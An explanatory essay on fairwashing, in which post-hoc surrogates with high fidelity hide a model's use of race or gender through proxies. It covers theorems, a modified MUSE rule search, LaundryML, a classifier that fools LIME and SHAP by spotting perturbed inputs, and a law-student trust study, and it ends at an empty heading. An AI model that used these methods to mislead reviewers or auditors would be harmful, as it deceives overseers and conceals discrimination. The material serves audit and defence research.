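# Misleading explanations that win unwarranted trust in AI models

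## What it means to approve a model from its explanation

Courts, banks and hospitals use machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from past records to predict the outcome of a new case. Somebody has to decide whether a given model is fit for use. Often that person cannot inspect the model and instead gets an explanation of it, such as a short list of rules or a chart of the factors that counted most. If the explanation looks sensible, they approve the model. But an explanation can look sensible, and even match the model's outputs almost perfectly, while leaving out what the model bases those outputs on. The reviewer may then trust a model they would have rejected had they seen how it works.

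Bail decisions in the United States are the standard example. Police there arrest over 10 million people a year, according to a 2017 figure that Lakkaraju and Bastani cite in *How do I fool you?* (2020). Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for a trial that may be months away. The law allows release only if the judge believes that the defendant will neither flee nor commit another crime. A model can also try to predict this. It takes in details such as the defendant's age, charge and criminal record, and outputs "risky" or "not risky".

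### Black boxes and post-hoc explanations

A black box is a model whose inner workings the reviewer cannot see or cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes models that are too complicated for anyone to understand from models that are trade secrets. COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in bail and parole decisions, is a trade secret. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could follow it well enough if its owner published it. Publishing a deep neural network would hardly help, because the reader would see a mass of numbers with no evident meaning.

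A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that someone produces after building the model, and that stays separate from it. One common form is the surrogate, a simple, readable model that imitates the black box. To make one, a developer runs the black box on a set of cases, records the outputs, and searches for a small set of rules that reproduces them. For bail, the result might look like this invented example:

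1. If the defendant has failed to appear in court before, then risky.
2. Otherwise, if the charge is a felony and the defendant has a past jail term, then risky.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant is under 21 and has two or more prior arrests, then risky.

If none of the three rules applies, the output is "not risky".

Rudin prints a real list of the same form, with three rules about age, sex and past offences, which predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS does on data from Broward County, Florida. An algorithm called CORELS learned that list directly from records of whom the police arrested again, so the list is the whole model. The invented list above is a surrogate that only imitates a black box, and the black box still makes the decisions. The two lists look alike, so a reviewer needs to know whether a list is the model or a surrogate for it.

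Feature attribution is another common form of explanation. It scores each input feature or word by its influence on an output. For one defendant, a past failure to appear might push strongly towards "risky" and a steady job weakly the other way. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), is a well-known way to compute these scores. It takes a single case, generates thousands of variants by removing parts of it, and runs the black box on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, with the variants closest to the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the scores. A LIME attribution is therefore itself a surrogate, but it describes the black box only for inputs close to that one case.

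People use explanations to make two kinds of decisions. In a sign-off review, a person reads an explanation of a whole model and decides whether it may be deployed, as when a county official decides whether judges can use a bail model. In a case-by-case review, a person reads the explanation of one output and decides whether to follow it, as a judge would with one defendant's score. Ribeiro and his co-authors made a similar distinction between trusting a model and trusting a prediction. A mistake at sign-off affects every defendant the model later scores, and if the model acts automatically, there may be no judge to catch it.

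### What the reviewer looks for

After reading the three invented rules, the county official would probably decide whether to approve the model based on which features appear. Lakkaraju and Bastani build their account of user trust on this idea. A prohibited feature is an input that reviewers think the model must not use, such as race or gender. A desired feature is one they expect it to use, such as past failure to appear in court. Reviewers are indifferent to the remaining features. These categories are based on reviewers' opinions, which may differ from what the law forbids and from what actually predicts flight. The three rules would do well by this standard because they mention past failures to appear and don't mention race or gender.

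Proxies make the test much less reliable. A proxy is a permitted feature that correlates with a prohibited one closely enough to substitute for it, as a zip code can for race. Rudin reports that age and criminal history correlate with race in every dataset on recidivism (reoffending after release) that her group has used. A model can therefore treat racial groups differently even without race as an input. A surrogate that uses only permitted features may also approximate the outputs of a model that uses race directly.

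### Fidelity, and the assumption behind it

The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is its fidelity. Write $B(x)$ for the black box's output on defendant $x$ and $E(x)$ for the explanation's output on the same defendant. Let $\ell$ be 0 if the two outputs are the same and 1 if they differ. Then

$$L(E,B)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\ell(E(x),B(x))\big], \qquad \text{fidelity}=1-L(E,B).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the population $p$ of defendants and has nothing to do with the explanation $E$. So $L$ is the expected disagreement, and fidelity is the share of cases in which surrogate and black box agree. Here are ten invented defendants, with the three rules as $E$:

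| Defendant | Relevant facts | E | B | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | aged 34, past failure to appear | risky | risky | 0 |
| 2 | aged 27, past failure to appear | risky | risky | 0 |
| 3 | aged 44, felony charge, past jail term | risky | risky | 0 |
| 4 | aged 19, three prior arrests | risky | risky | 0 |
| 5 | aged 30, felony charge, no record | not risky | not risky | 0 |
| 6 | aged 52, minor charge, no record | not risky | not risky | 0 |
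| 7 | aged 47, minor charge, past jail term | not risky | risky | 1 |
| 8 | aged 20, minor charge, one prior arrest | not risky | not risky | 0 |
| 9 | aged 38, felony charge, one prior arrest, no jail term | not risky | not risky | 0 |
| 10 | aged 23, past failure to appear | risky | risky | 0 |

The outputs differ in one case out of ten, so $L = 0.1$ and fidelity is 0.9. The table has no column for what the defendants went on to do, because fidelity only compares one model with another. A surrogate with perfect fidelity therefore copies all of the black box's mistakes.

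The figure also depends on whose cases are averaged. Fidelity is two thirds among the three of the ten defendants who are over 40, and perfect among the other seven. The overall score, 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.9, does not show this difference. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured a similar effect with local surrogates on artificial data. The average squared gap between the surrogate's probabilities and the model's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood of a case but 0.109 close to the case itself, where a local explanation most needs to be right. Burger picked cases on which the model was almost exactly undecided, so the gap may well be smaller for other cases.

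Requiring higher fidelity in every subgroup would still leave a larger problem. Fidelity measures only how closely the explanation's outputs match the black box's, regardless of how the black box arrived at them. To conclude from matching outputs that the model is free of bias, a reviewer must also assume that if fidelity is high, the model's biases will show in the explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani identify this assumption as the basis of the existing methods.

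A few rules can match a racially biased model's predictions nearly all the time without mentioning race, mainly because they can use proxies, which are features that correlate with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even when the rules match every prediction. They also showed law students explanations that left out race and gender, and most of those students approved a model that uses both. An explanation with high fidelity to a model's predictions may therefore not be faithful, in the sense of reporting what the model actually uses.

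The assumption can also lead to a false accusation. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to COMPAS, found that the surrogate depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Even if she is wrong about COMPAS, a surrogate's use of a feature does not prove that the model uses it.

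More recent evidence comes from *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), which gave eleven language models the same yes-or-no reading questions, then deleted the text one sentence at a time to see which sentences affected each answer. It measured agreement between pairs of models by $r^2$, the share of variation in one model's results that the other's can account for. The median was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions, so models that agreed on an answer often differed in which sentences affected it. The gap narrowed among questions with the same correct answer and reversed where both models were right, so one shouldn't read too much into its size. The study also compared full language models rather than readable surrogates. Still, the result supports the same conclusion, that matching outputs are weak evidence of matching reasons.

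### Trust and warranted trust

Approval is a form of trust, and *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines trust precisely enough to test. A person trusts a model if they believe it will keep to some "contract" and accept the risk that it won't. For the bail model, the contract might be that race doesn't affect the output. The model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is warranted if it results from the model's trustworthiness.

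Jacovi and Miller illustrate the difference between warranted and unwarranted trust with a polished screen design. If users trust a model because its interface looks good, making its predictions worse won't change their trust, so that trust is unwarranted. Their test is to measure trust, change how trustworthy the model really is, and measure trust again. In the bail example, a tester would secretly swap a model that ignores race for one that uses it. If the official sees the same three rules both times and approves both models, the approval is not evidence of whether a model uses race.

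By this strict definition, trust in a good model can also be unwarranted, if the reviewer trusts it for an unrelated reason. The more obvious and more dangerous case is trust in a model or an answer that does not deserve it. An explanation is misleading when it leads a reviewer to judge the model differently than they would if they knew how it worked, even if everything the explanation says about the model's outputs is true.

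### The early hope and the early warnings

The idea that explanations could justify trust owes much to LIME, a method introduced in the paper "Why Should I Trust You?" Ribeiro and colleagues argued that accuracy on test data is a poor guide to how a model will behave in use, and that people can spot a bad model if they see its reasons. In one experiment that supported this, they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each image had driven the prediction, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

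The experiment was a small but real success for explanations, though its explanation showed the snow and nobody had an interest in leaving it out. We can learn little from it about a reviewer who is given an explanation that omits the snow.

Research on explainable AI then grew quickly, helped by a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched in 2016 to help users "appropriately trust" AI systems. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a modest correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and user trust, or roughly 4% of the variation. Even a stronger correlation would not show whether the trust was warranted.

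In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published the same year as LIME, Lipton (2016) warned that developers who optimise post-hoc explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands might, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. Lipton compared this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial discrimination.

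Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation has the highest fidelity its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some fidelity to suit its readers' preferences and abilities. Persuasion can be harmless, and Herman gives the example of cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can understand it. But users tend to trust explanations that match what they already expect, so researchers who tune explanations to do well in user studies may drift towards confirming those expectations. Herman asks when such tailoring becomes unethical manipulation and leaves the question open. The distinction relies on fidelity to identify honest explanations, which is a weakness because an explanation can have very high fidelity and still leave out race.

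Both warnings allow for explanations that mislead by accident. Misleading people deliberately is called fairwashing, which *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines as promoting the false perception that a model is fair when it might not be. The paper describes a company that fears an audit and shows the auditor a surrogate fairer than the model it uses. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) ties the term more closely to the method, as the risk that someone manipulates a post-hoc explanation so that a fairer model appears to explain an unfair black box.

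## How an explanation can match a model's outputs and hide what it uses

Suppose a bail model scores 1,000 defendants, 500 from each of two racial groups (all numbers here are invented). The defendants live in two districts, with 485 members of group 1 in district 1 and 485 members of group 2 in district 2. The model uses only race, labeling everyone in group 1 "risky" and everyone in group 2 "not risky". A developer then fits a surrogate that is not allowed to use race. The resulting surrogate has one rule, which labels defendants "risky" if they live in district 1, using district as a proxy for race.

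| Group | District | Defendants | Model | Surrogate | Same output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 485 | risky | risky | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 15 | risky | not risky | no |
| 2 | 2 | 485 | not risky | not risky | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | not risky | risky | no |

The outputs agree for 970 of the 1,000 defendants, so fidelity is 97%. If we change the race in every record and leave the district alone, the model's output changes for every defendant and the surrogate's for none. The two then agree on only 30 of the altered records, so fidelity falls to 3%. The usual fidelity score does not reflect this because it averages over real defendants, whose race and district nearly always go together.

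The surrogate's 97% fidelity is good enough for practical purposes only as long as people don't move between districts. If 100 members of group 1 move from district 1 to district 2, the model still flags them, the surrogate doesn't, and fidelity drops to 87%. Its rule also gives the wrong reason for every defendant, including the 970 whose output it gets right. The surrogate still produces the racial disparity. Anyone who counted its flags by race would find 485 of 500 people flagged in one group and 15 of 500 in the other, but the reviewer sees only the district rule.

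### A definition of "misleading"

Lakkaraju and Bastani turn this situation into a small formal framework. They write $O(E)=1$ if the user trusts the black box $B$ after seeing the explanation $E$, and $O(E)=0$ if not. They write $O^*(B)=1$ if the black box really is trustworthy, and 0 otherwise. The explanation is misleading if

$$O(E)\neq O^*(B).$$

The definition covers mistakes in both directions, so an explanation that makes people reject a good model is misleading too. Applying it requires knowing the correct verdict $O^*(B)$. To find that verdict, Lakkaraju and Bastani build a "black box" that is secretly a readable set of rules, show those rules to some people, and ask whether they would trust the model. The correct verdict is therefore the one reviewers would reach if they could see how the model works.

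For their theorems, Lakkaraju and Bastani predict the verdicts instead, assuming that people judge by which features appear. An explanation or a black box is acceptable if it includes the desired features and leaves out the prohibited ones. The predicted user trusts the black box if the explanation is acceptable and its disagreement with the black box, $L(E,B)$, is at most some tolerance $\epsilon_+$. If shown the black box itself, the same user would trust it if it was acceptable. When these two predicted verdicts differ, Lakkaraju and Bastani call the explanation "potentially misleading".

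### Perfect fidelity does not help

Their Theorem 3.1 states that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading. The proof needs only one example. Let each person have two features, a desired one $x_1$ and a prohibited one $x_2$. Draw $x_1$ from a standard normal distribution and set $x_2=x_1$, so the two are always equal. Define

$$B(x_1,x_2)=1 \text{ if } x_2\ge 0, \qquad E(x_1,x_2)=1 \text{ if } x_1\ge 0,$$

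with output 0 otherwise. The black box uses the prohibited feature and ignores the desired one, so a user who saw its workings would reject it. The explanation does the reverse, so it is acceptable. Because $x_1=x_2$ for everyone, the two outputs always match and $L(E,B)=0$, which is within any tolerance. The user therefore approves a model that they would have rejected. ∎

The two functions still differ at the point $(1,-1)$, where the explanation outputs 1 and the black box outputs 0. Nobody in the population has those values, so testing on real people would never reveal the difference. The same would happen in the bail example if all 500 members of each group lived in "their" district.

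### Imperfect proxies

Real proxies are rarely perfect, and Theorem 3.2 covers them. It takes a black box $B$ that users would reject if they saw its workings and gives a condition under which a potentially misleading explanation must exist:

$$L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A\le\epsilon_+ .$$

The terms are as follows, with invented values.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $L(E,B)$ | disagreement between the black box and its best readable explanation $E$, which may use any feature | 0.02 |
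| $\epsilon_R$ | disagreement between the black box and $B_+$, the closest model, readable or not, that users would find acceptable | 0.03 |
| $\epsilon_A$ | extra disagreement when an explanation of $B_+$ must itself be acceptable | 0.01 |
| $\epsilon_+$ | the most disagreement users tolerate | 0.10 |

The left side is 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.09, which is within the tolerance. So there is an explanation that contains the desired features, leaves out the prohibited ones and has a fidelity of at least 91%. If $\epsilon_R$ were 0.05, the sum would be 0.13 and the theorem would not apply. A misleading explanation might still exist, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

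The printed definition of $\epsilon_A$ has its sign reversed. Let $E'$ be the best explanation of $B_+$ among all readable ones, and $E_+$ the best among the acceptable ones. Both the conference paper and Lakkaraju and Bastani's preprint define $\epsilon_A$ as $L(E',B_+)-L(E_+,B_+)$ and state that it is at least zero. But $E'$ comes from the larger set, so it disagrees with $B_+$ no more than $E_+$ does, and the printed difference can never be positive. The gap should be

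$$\epsilon_A=L(E_+,B_+)-L(E',B_+)\ge 0 .$$

The printed proof has a related slip. It describes $E'$ as the explanation with the greatest error, and its inequalities give an upper bound on $L(E,B)$, but the theorem needs one on $L(E_+,B)$. With the gap's direction corrected, the theorem holds and the proof is short.

It relies on one fact. If two models disagree on a case, any third model must disagree with at least one of them on that case. Averaging over cases gives $L(F,G)\le L(F,H)+L(H,G)$ for any three models. Then

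$$\begin{aligned}
L(E_+,B) &\le L(E_+,B_+)+\epsilon_R \\
&= L(E',B_+)+\epsilon_A+\epsilon_R \\
&\le L(E,B_+)+\epsilon_A+\epsilon_R \\
&\le L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A \;\le\; \epsilon_+ .
\end{aligned}$$

The first and fourth lines go through $B_+$ and $B$ respectively, which is why $\epsilon_R$ counts twice. The second line uses the corrected definition, and the third holds because no readable explanation fits $B_+$ better than $E'$ does. So $E_+$ is acceptable and within the tolerance, and users who see it approve a model they would have rejected. ∎

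In the bail example, suppose the reviewer prohibits race and requires no particular feature. The best readable explanation that is allowed to use race is the model itself, so $L(E,B)=0$. The closest acceptable model is the district rule, so $\epsilon_R=0.03$. That rule is already readable, so $\epsilon_A=0$. The theorem guarantees a misleading explanation with at least 94% fidelity, and the actual fidelity is 97%.

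How often the condition holds depends on the data. The restriction error $\epsilon_R$ is small when the permitted features reveal the prohibited one. *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where a single feature is enough, since a marital status of "husband" or "wife" reveals a person's gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani also expect $\epsilon_A$ to be small, because $B_+$ doesn't use prohibited features and so an explanation of it shouldn't need them. This reasoning may fail when it takes many features to reconstruct the prohibited one. If reconstructing race takes thirty weakly related features, $B_+$ may manage it while a short list of rules cannot. An explanation that could mention race would then fit $B_+$ much better than one that could not, and $\epsilon_A$ would be large. Keeping a surrogate short enough to read therefore gives some protection in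 such cases, but none against a single strong proxy.

Both theorems also assume that users judge by which features appear. Without that assumption, they show only that a surrogate can look innocent and fit well, and experiments would have to test whether it fools anyone. A reviewer who also prohibited known proxies would be harder to satisfy, because removing district from the permitted features raises $\epsilon_R$. But the reviewer would have to know which features are proxies, and several weak proxies together may be as effective as a strong one.

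### How to build a misleading surrogate

Lakkaraju and Bastani produced such surrogates by modifying MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), a tool that Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*. They designed MUSE to explain models honestly. If a doctor wants to know how a depression model's predictions differ between patients who smoke and those who don't, for example, MUSE produces a set of rules organised around that question.

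Each rule is a triple $(q,s,c)$. The outer condition $q$ picks out a part of the population, such as defendants charged with a felony. The rule gives $c$ as the model's output for people in that part who also meet the inner condition $s$. If several rules apply to a person, the explanation uses the one that agrees with the black box most often. If none applies, it uses the output that the black box most often gives to people whom no rule covers.

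Like other surrogate methods, MUSE starts from the black box's recorded outputs. It then builds the set in two steps.

1. It searches the data for combinations of feature values that occur often, such as "age at least 50 and female". These become two pools of candidates, $\mathcal{ND}$ for outer conditions and $\mathcal{DL}$ for inner ones.
2. It picks the rule set $R$ from these pools, and from the possible outputs $\mathcal{C}$, that scores highest on a weighted sum of five measures:

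$$\max_{R\subseteq \mathcal{ND}\times\mathcal{DL}\times\mathcal{C}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{5}\lambda_i f_i(R).$$

The measure $f_1$ rewards using few conditions, and $f_2$ rewards keeping the features in the outer conditions separate from those in the inner ones. A set scores well on $f_3$ if few people fall under more than one rule, and on $f_4$ if many people fall under at least one. $f_5$ rewards fidelity, meaning agreement with the black box. The weights $\lambda_i$ set the balance between the five measures, and the user also caps the number of rules, the length of each condition and the number of outer conditions. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017), which presents an earlier version of the method, treats fidelity and readability as competing objectives, because fidelity requires detail that conflicts with the simplicity readers need.

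Finding the best set of rules is computationally infeasible in general, so MUSE uses a local search that adds, removes and swaps rules while the score improves. With three caps, this search provably reaches at least about a fifth of the best score. This guarantee is weak because the formula subtracts each penalty from a very large constant to keep every measure positive. With weights of similar size, even an empty set of rules would meet the guarantee. Showing that a surrogate fits therefore requires measuring its fidelity on new cases.

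Lakkaraju and Bastani make two changes. They delete every candidate condition that mentions a prohibited feature, which leaves the smaller pools $\mathcal{ND}_+$ and $\mathcal{DL}_+$. They also add a sixth measure, which counts how many of the desired features $D$ appear anywhere in the rules:

$$\max_{R\subseteq \mathcal{ND}_+\times\mathcal{DL}_+\times\mathcal{C}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{5}\lambda_i f_i(R)+\lambda_6\sum_{d\in D}\mathbb{I}[d\text{ appears in }R].$$

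Here $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The explanation can't include prohibited features. Desired features are optional but add a bonus, which doesn't depend on how many people a rule affects. If past failure to appear is a desired feature, a rule that mentions it adds the same bonus whether it covers a dozen defendants or thousands. The same local search still works, because each further rule can add a bonus only for desired features that are still missing.

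The changes are small. The original MUSE already lets users restrict the outer conditions to features that interest them, and deleting the conditions that mention race is a similar restriction. The procedure doesn't require access to the inside of the black box, or even knowledge that it uses race. A developer with good intentions who removed race from the candidates because they felt it didn't belong in an explanation would get the same surrogate as one who wanted to deceive.

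On real bail data, barring the surrogate from mentioning race and gender barely reduced its fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants, with 37 features each, and built a model that uses race and gender but not past failures to appear or past jail terms. The model splits defendants by race first, and one of its rules outputs "risky" for African American men who don't pay rent. The misleading surrogate splits them by current offence, and one of its rules outputs "risky" for anyone charged with a felony who has at least one prior arrest and has failed to appear before. Its fidelity on held-out cases was 98.2%, against 98.9% for a surrogate that could also mention race and gender. Of the law students who saw the misleading surrogate, 88% approved the model.

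#### Hiding the disparity as well

The modified MUSE controls which features appear, but its surrogate may still flag one group far more often than another. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues targeted this disparity with LaundryML, an algorithm that searches many rule lists for ones that have high fidelity to an unfair model but are much less unfair by a chosen statistical measure. Reducing the disparity must also reduce fidelity somewhat. In the bail example, the model flags 100% of group 1 and 0% of group 2, so a surrogate that halved this gap to 50 percentage points would have to disagree with the model on at least a quarter of the defendants.

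Ordinary models have smaller gaps, so a surrogate can hide them with less loss of fidelity. Aïvodji and colleagues measured this loss in 2021 on four datasets, with several kinds of black box and four measures of unfairness. They fitted surrogates that were at most half as unfair as the model. Fidelity stayed above 96% for a bank's marketing data, 92% for income data, 90% for credit defaults and 81% for COMPAS. The COMPAS models also had the largest gaps to hide. For example, the rates at which they flagged Black and white defendants differed by 24 to 28 percentage points.

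### Why expertise cannot supply the missing information

A better reviewer may not solve this problem, because the same explanation can have the same fidelity for a model that never uses race. Suppose a second bail model flags defendants by district, except that a defendant's employment record reverses the output for 30 of the 1,000. The district rule is a surrogate for this model too, again with 97% fidelity. Here the rule is a fair summary, since it names the main feature the model uses and leaves out a minor one.

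A reviewer who receives the district rule and the 97% figure therefore has the same information whether or not the model uses race. Approving would be wrong for the model that uses race, and rejecting would be wrong for the model that doesn't, at least by the reviewer's own standard, which prohibits race and allows district. Deciding by coin flip would still lead to mistakes about both models. In the notation above, $O$ depends only on $E$, so it can't differ between two models with the same $E$, however much the reviewer knows about criminal law.

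An expert who knows that district correlates with race in this city may become suspicious, but the suspicion applies equally to both models. The expert may also know from experience that one in five models of this kind uses race. Approving every such model would then be wrong one time in five, and no way of reading the rule would lower that error rate. The expert can, however, ask for other evidence, such as the model's outputs on records in which only the race has changed.

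An expert might also object to any model that follows district so closely, whether or not it uses race. That standard is reasonable, and both models fail it, so the surrogate no longer separates a good model from a bad one. But the standard concerns results, and to apply it the reviewer needs a count of the flags by race, which isn't in the rule.

One surrogate can also fit several models in practice. Aïvodji and colleagues fitted a fairer-looking surrogate to a neural network that predicts income, with 95% fidelity. Without refitting, the same surrogate had 94%, 95% and 93% fidelity to three other types of model trained on the same data. All four models had learned the same task and largely agreed, so this doesn't test whether fidelity can distinguish a clean model from a biased one, but it shows that a high fidelity score does little to tie a surrogate to one particular model. The study's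 surrogates also had nearly the same fidelity on people whose records weren't used to fit them, so checking the explanations on new cases would have exposed few of them.

Comparing fidelity between subgroups is a better check. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that large gaps can suggest fairwashing, but that any imperfect surrogate will have some gaps and no method eliminates fairwashing completely. In the bail example, this check would show no gap, because fidelity is 97% in both racial groups and in both districts.

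#### The same problem for a single decision

An explanation of a single decision can't prove that a service doesn't discriminate. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and tells them it was their shoes. A model is legitimate, in the paper's terms, if changing only the discriminatory features never changes its output. A dishonest service can decide with an illegitimate model, then explain the decision using an invented legitimate model that gives the same output for that customer. Such a model always exists. If there are two possible outputs, exactly half of all possible legitimate models give the one the customer received. The customer can check that the explanation fits their own case, but it would fit whether or not the service discriminated.

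Comparing two cases can prove that a model uses a feature its explanations hide. If two people have the same legitimate features but get different outputs, the model must be using something else. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair and prove that every discriminatory model has at least one. In the bail example, any defendant and a copy with the other race form such a pair, so one query would be enough. These pairs are harder to find in ordinary models. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German credit records and replaced a customer's employment, age, sex and marital status, and foreigner status with those of another customer. The output changed in only 4.25% of cases on average.

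### Changing the model instead of the explanation

In the cases so far, the developer chose the explanation but did not change the model. A reviewer might try to avoid this problem by running a standard attribution tool, such as LIME, themselves. A developer can prepare for that by altering the model.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploit the way these tools work. SHAP, like LIME, changes a case's features and watches how the output responds. It then divides the difference between the case's output and the average output among the features. Many of the altered cases look unlike any real person, so a program can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues trained one to do so and put it in front of two models. Real-looking cases go to a biased model, and artificial-looking ones go to a harmless model:

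$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On the COMPAS data, the biased model $f$ used only race, and the harmless model $\psi$ used only an invented feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the invented feature first for every held-out defendant, although the combined model still decided all of those cases by race. The attack was less effective against SHAP. It moved race out of first place for 84% of defendants, and the combined model matched the biased one on only 91% of real cases. The attack also needs a detector that can distinguish real cases from artificial ones reasonably well. When the detector was poor, both tools correctly ranked race first. The attack remains a standard test for new explanation methods. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeats the set-up on the same three datasets to compare its method with LIME and SHAP.

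Dimanov and colleagues took trained neural networks and continued the training with a penalty on how steeply the model's error changes with a sensitive feature, such as gender. After this retraining, a small change in the gender value near a real data point has almost no effect, but the outputs for "male" and "female" can still differ. Many attribution methods measure this kind of local slope. On census income data, LIME ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,000 people before the retraining and about 29 after it. Five other attribution methods changed in the same way.

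After the retraining, accuracy on that data fell by less than three percentage points, but about 10% of the model's outputs changed. Its measured unfairness rose in some tests and fell in others, with no clear pattern. A low score for gender therefore didn't indicate whether the model treated men and women equally.

A developer has some room to manipulate an explanation even without altering the model or the explanation tool. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues, 2025) shows that routine choices in preparing the data, such as how to group ages or encode race, can change how important a feature looks in SHAP. A developer could use such choices to obscure discrimination, and each would look like ordinary data cleaning.

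## The bail experiment with law students

Both theorems assume that people judge a model by which features its explanation mentions. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this assumption on law students. They asked the students which features a bail model should use, built a model that went against their answers, then had them approve or reject it after reading different explanations.

### The students and their vote

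All 47 participants were enrolled at a law school. Sixteen said they had in-depth knowledge of how judges decide bail, and the other 31 said they had at least some familiarity. Lakkaraju and Bastani call them domain experts. That label is generous because the students rated their own knowledge and the paper mentions no practical experience. There were 27 men and 20 women, and 5 of the 47 were African American.

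The roughly 32,000 bail records came from state courts and covered defendants released between 1990 and 2009. The 37 features included age, race, housing, family, current charge and criminal record. A defendant counted as "risky" if they had fled or committed a new crime after release.

Each student went through all 37 features and marked those a model should use and those it should leave out. Race and gender topped the prohibited list, while past jail terms and past failures to appear topped the desired list. These four were well ahead of the other features in their lists, so Lakkaraju and Bastani used them for the rest of the study and treated the students as indifferent to the other 33.

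### A model built to be rejected

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used both prohibited features and neither desired one. They used their modified version of MUSE to fit it to what the defendants actually did instead of to another model's outputs. It predicted the outcome correctly for 83.28% of held-out defendants. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report what share of defendants were risky, so we can't tell how much better this is than labelling everyone "not risky".

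The table shows some of the model's rules next to some from the misleading surrogate. The two sets divide the defendants differently, so rules in the same row don't correspond to each other.

| Some of the model's rules | Some of the surrogate's rules |
|---|---|
| Not African American, prior felony, crime status "active": risky | Felony charge, past failure to appear, at least one prior arrest: risky |
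| Not African American, no prior convictions: not risky | Felony charge, crime status "active", no house, no children: risky |
| African American, male, pays no rent: risky | Misdemeanor charge, more than one prior arrest, past jail term: risky |
| African American, no partner at home, no college: risky | Misdemeanor charge, at most one prior arrest, past jail term, no house, no children: risky |
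| No rule applies: not risky | No rule applies: not risky |

The model applies different standards to defendants of different races. If a defendant isn't African American, only a criminal record can make him "risky". If he is, none of the rules uses his record, and he can be "risky" because of his rent, his education or the lack of a partner.

One hypothetical defendant is a childless 25-year-old man who earns a low wage, lives with his parents and pays no rent. He has been arrested for the first time, for a misdemeanor. The model outputs "risky" if he is African American and "not risky" if he is white. The surrogate outputs "not risky" either way, so a student who read it would have had no hint that his race affected the model's output.

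The surrogate also gets the model's output wrong for him. Its fidelity was 98.2% on roughly 8,000 held-out defendants, so it must have been wrong about the model's output for about 140 of them. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report who these defendants were. If most were African American men, a careful reader might have noticed the problem from a fidelity score for that group alone.

### Four versions and one question

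Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. (The other six tried a version in which they could query the model.) Each of the 41 was assigned at random to see either the model's own rules or one of three explanations of it, along with the fidelity. The four versions cover every combination of two choices, whether race and gender appear and whether the two desired features appear:

| | Desired features absent | Desired features present |
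|---|---|---|
| **Race and gender present** | the model itself (fidelity 100%) | explanation with fidelity 98.9% |
| **Race and gender absent** | explanation with fidelity 97.3% | explanation with fidelity 98.2% |

The explanation at the bottom right is the surrogate whose rules appear above.

Lakkaraju and Bastani kept the fidelities close together so that differences in trust would have to come from the explanations' content. The fidelities still differed slightly, but this can't explain the results, because the explanation with the highest fidelity won the least trust of the three.

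Before they started, the students read a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal. They had no time limit. A short introduction said that "state-of-the-art ML" had generated the explanation and that the model was meant to assist judges in bail decisions. The students answered yes or no when asked whether what they had read made them trust the model enough to put it into use, and then wrote down why.

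Among the students who saw the model itself, 9.1% said yes. Trust was almost the same, at 10%, among those whose explanation included race and gender as well as the desired features, past jail terms and failures to appear. When the explanation left out all four features, 70% said yes, and when it left out only race and gender, 88% did. Lakkaraju and Bastani add that the students' written reasons were mainly about whether race and gender appeared, but don't quote any.

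The warning evidently did not stop most students from approving a model they would have rejected if they had seen the model itself. How much it helped is unknown because every group received it. A reader can also understand that an explanation is correlational without realising that it may omit the feature the model splits on first.

### The numbers behind the percentages

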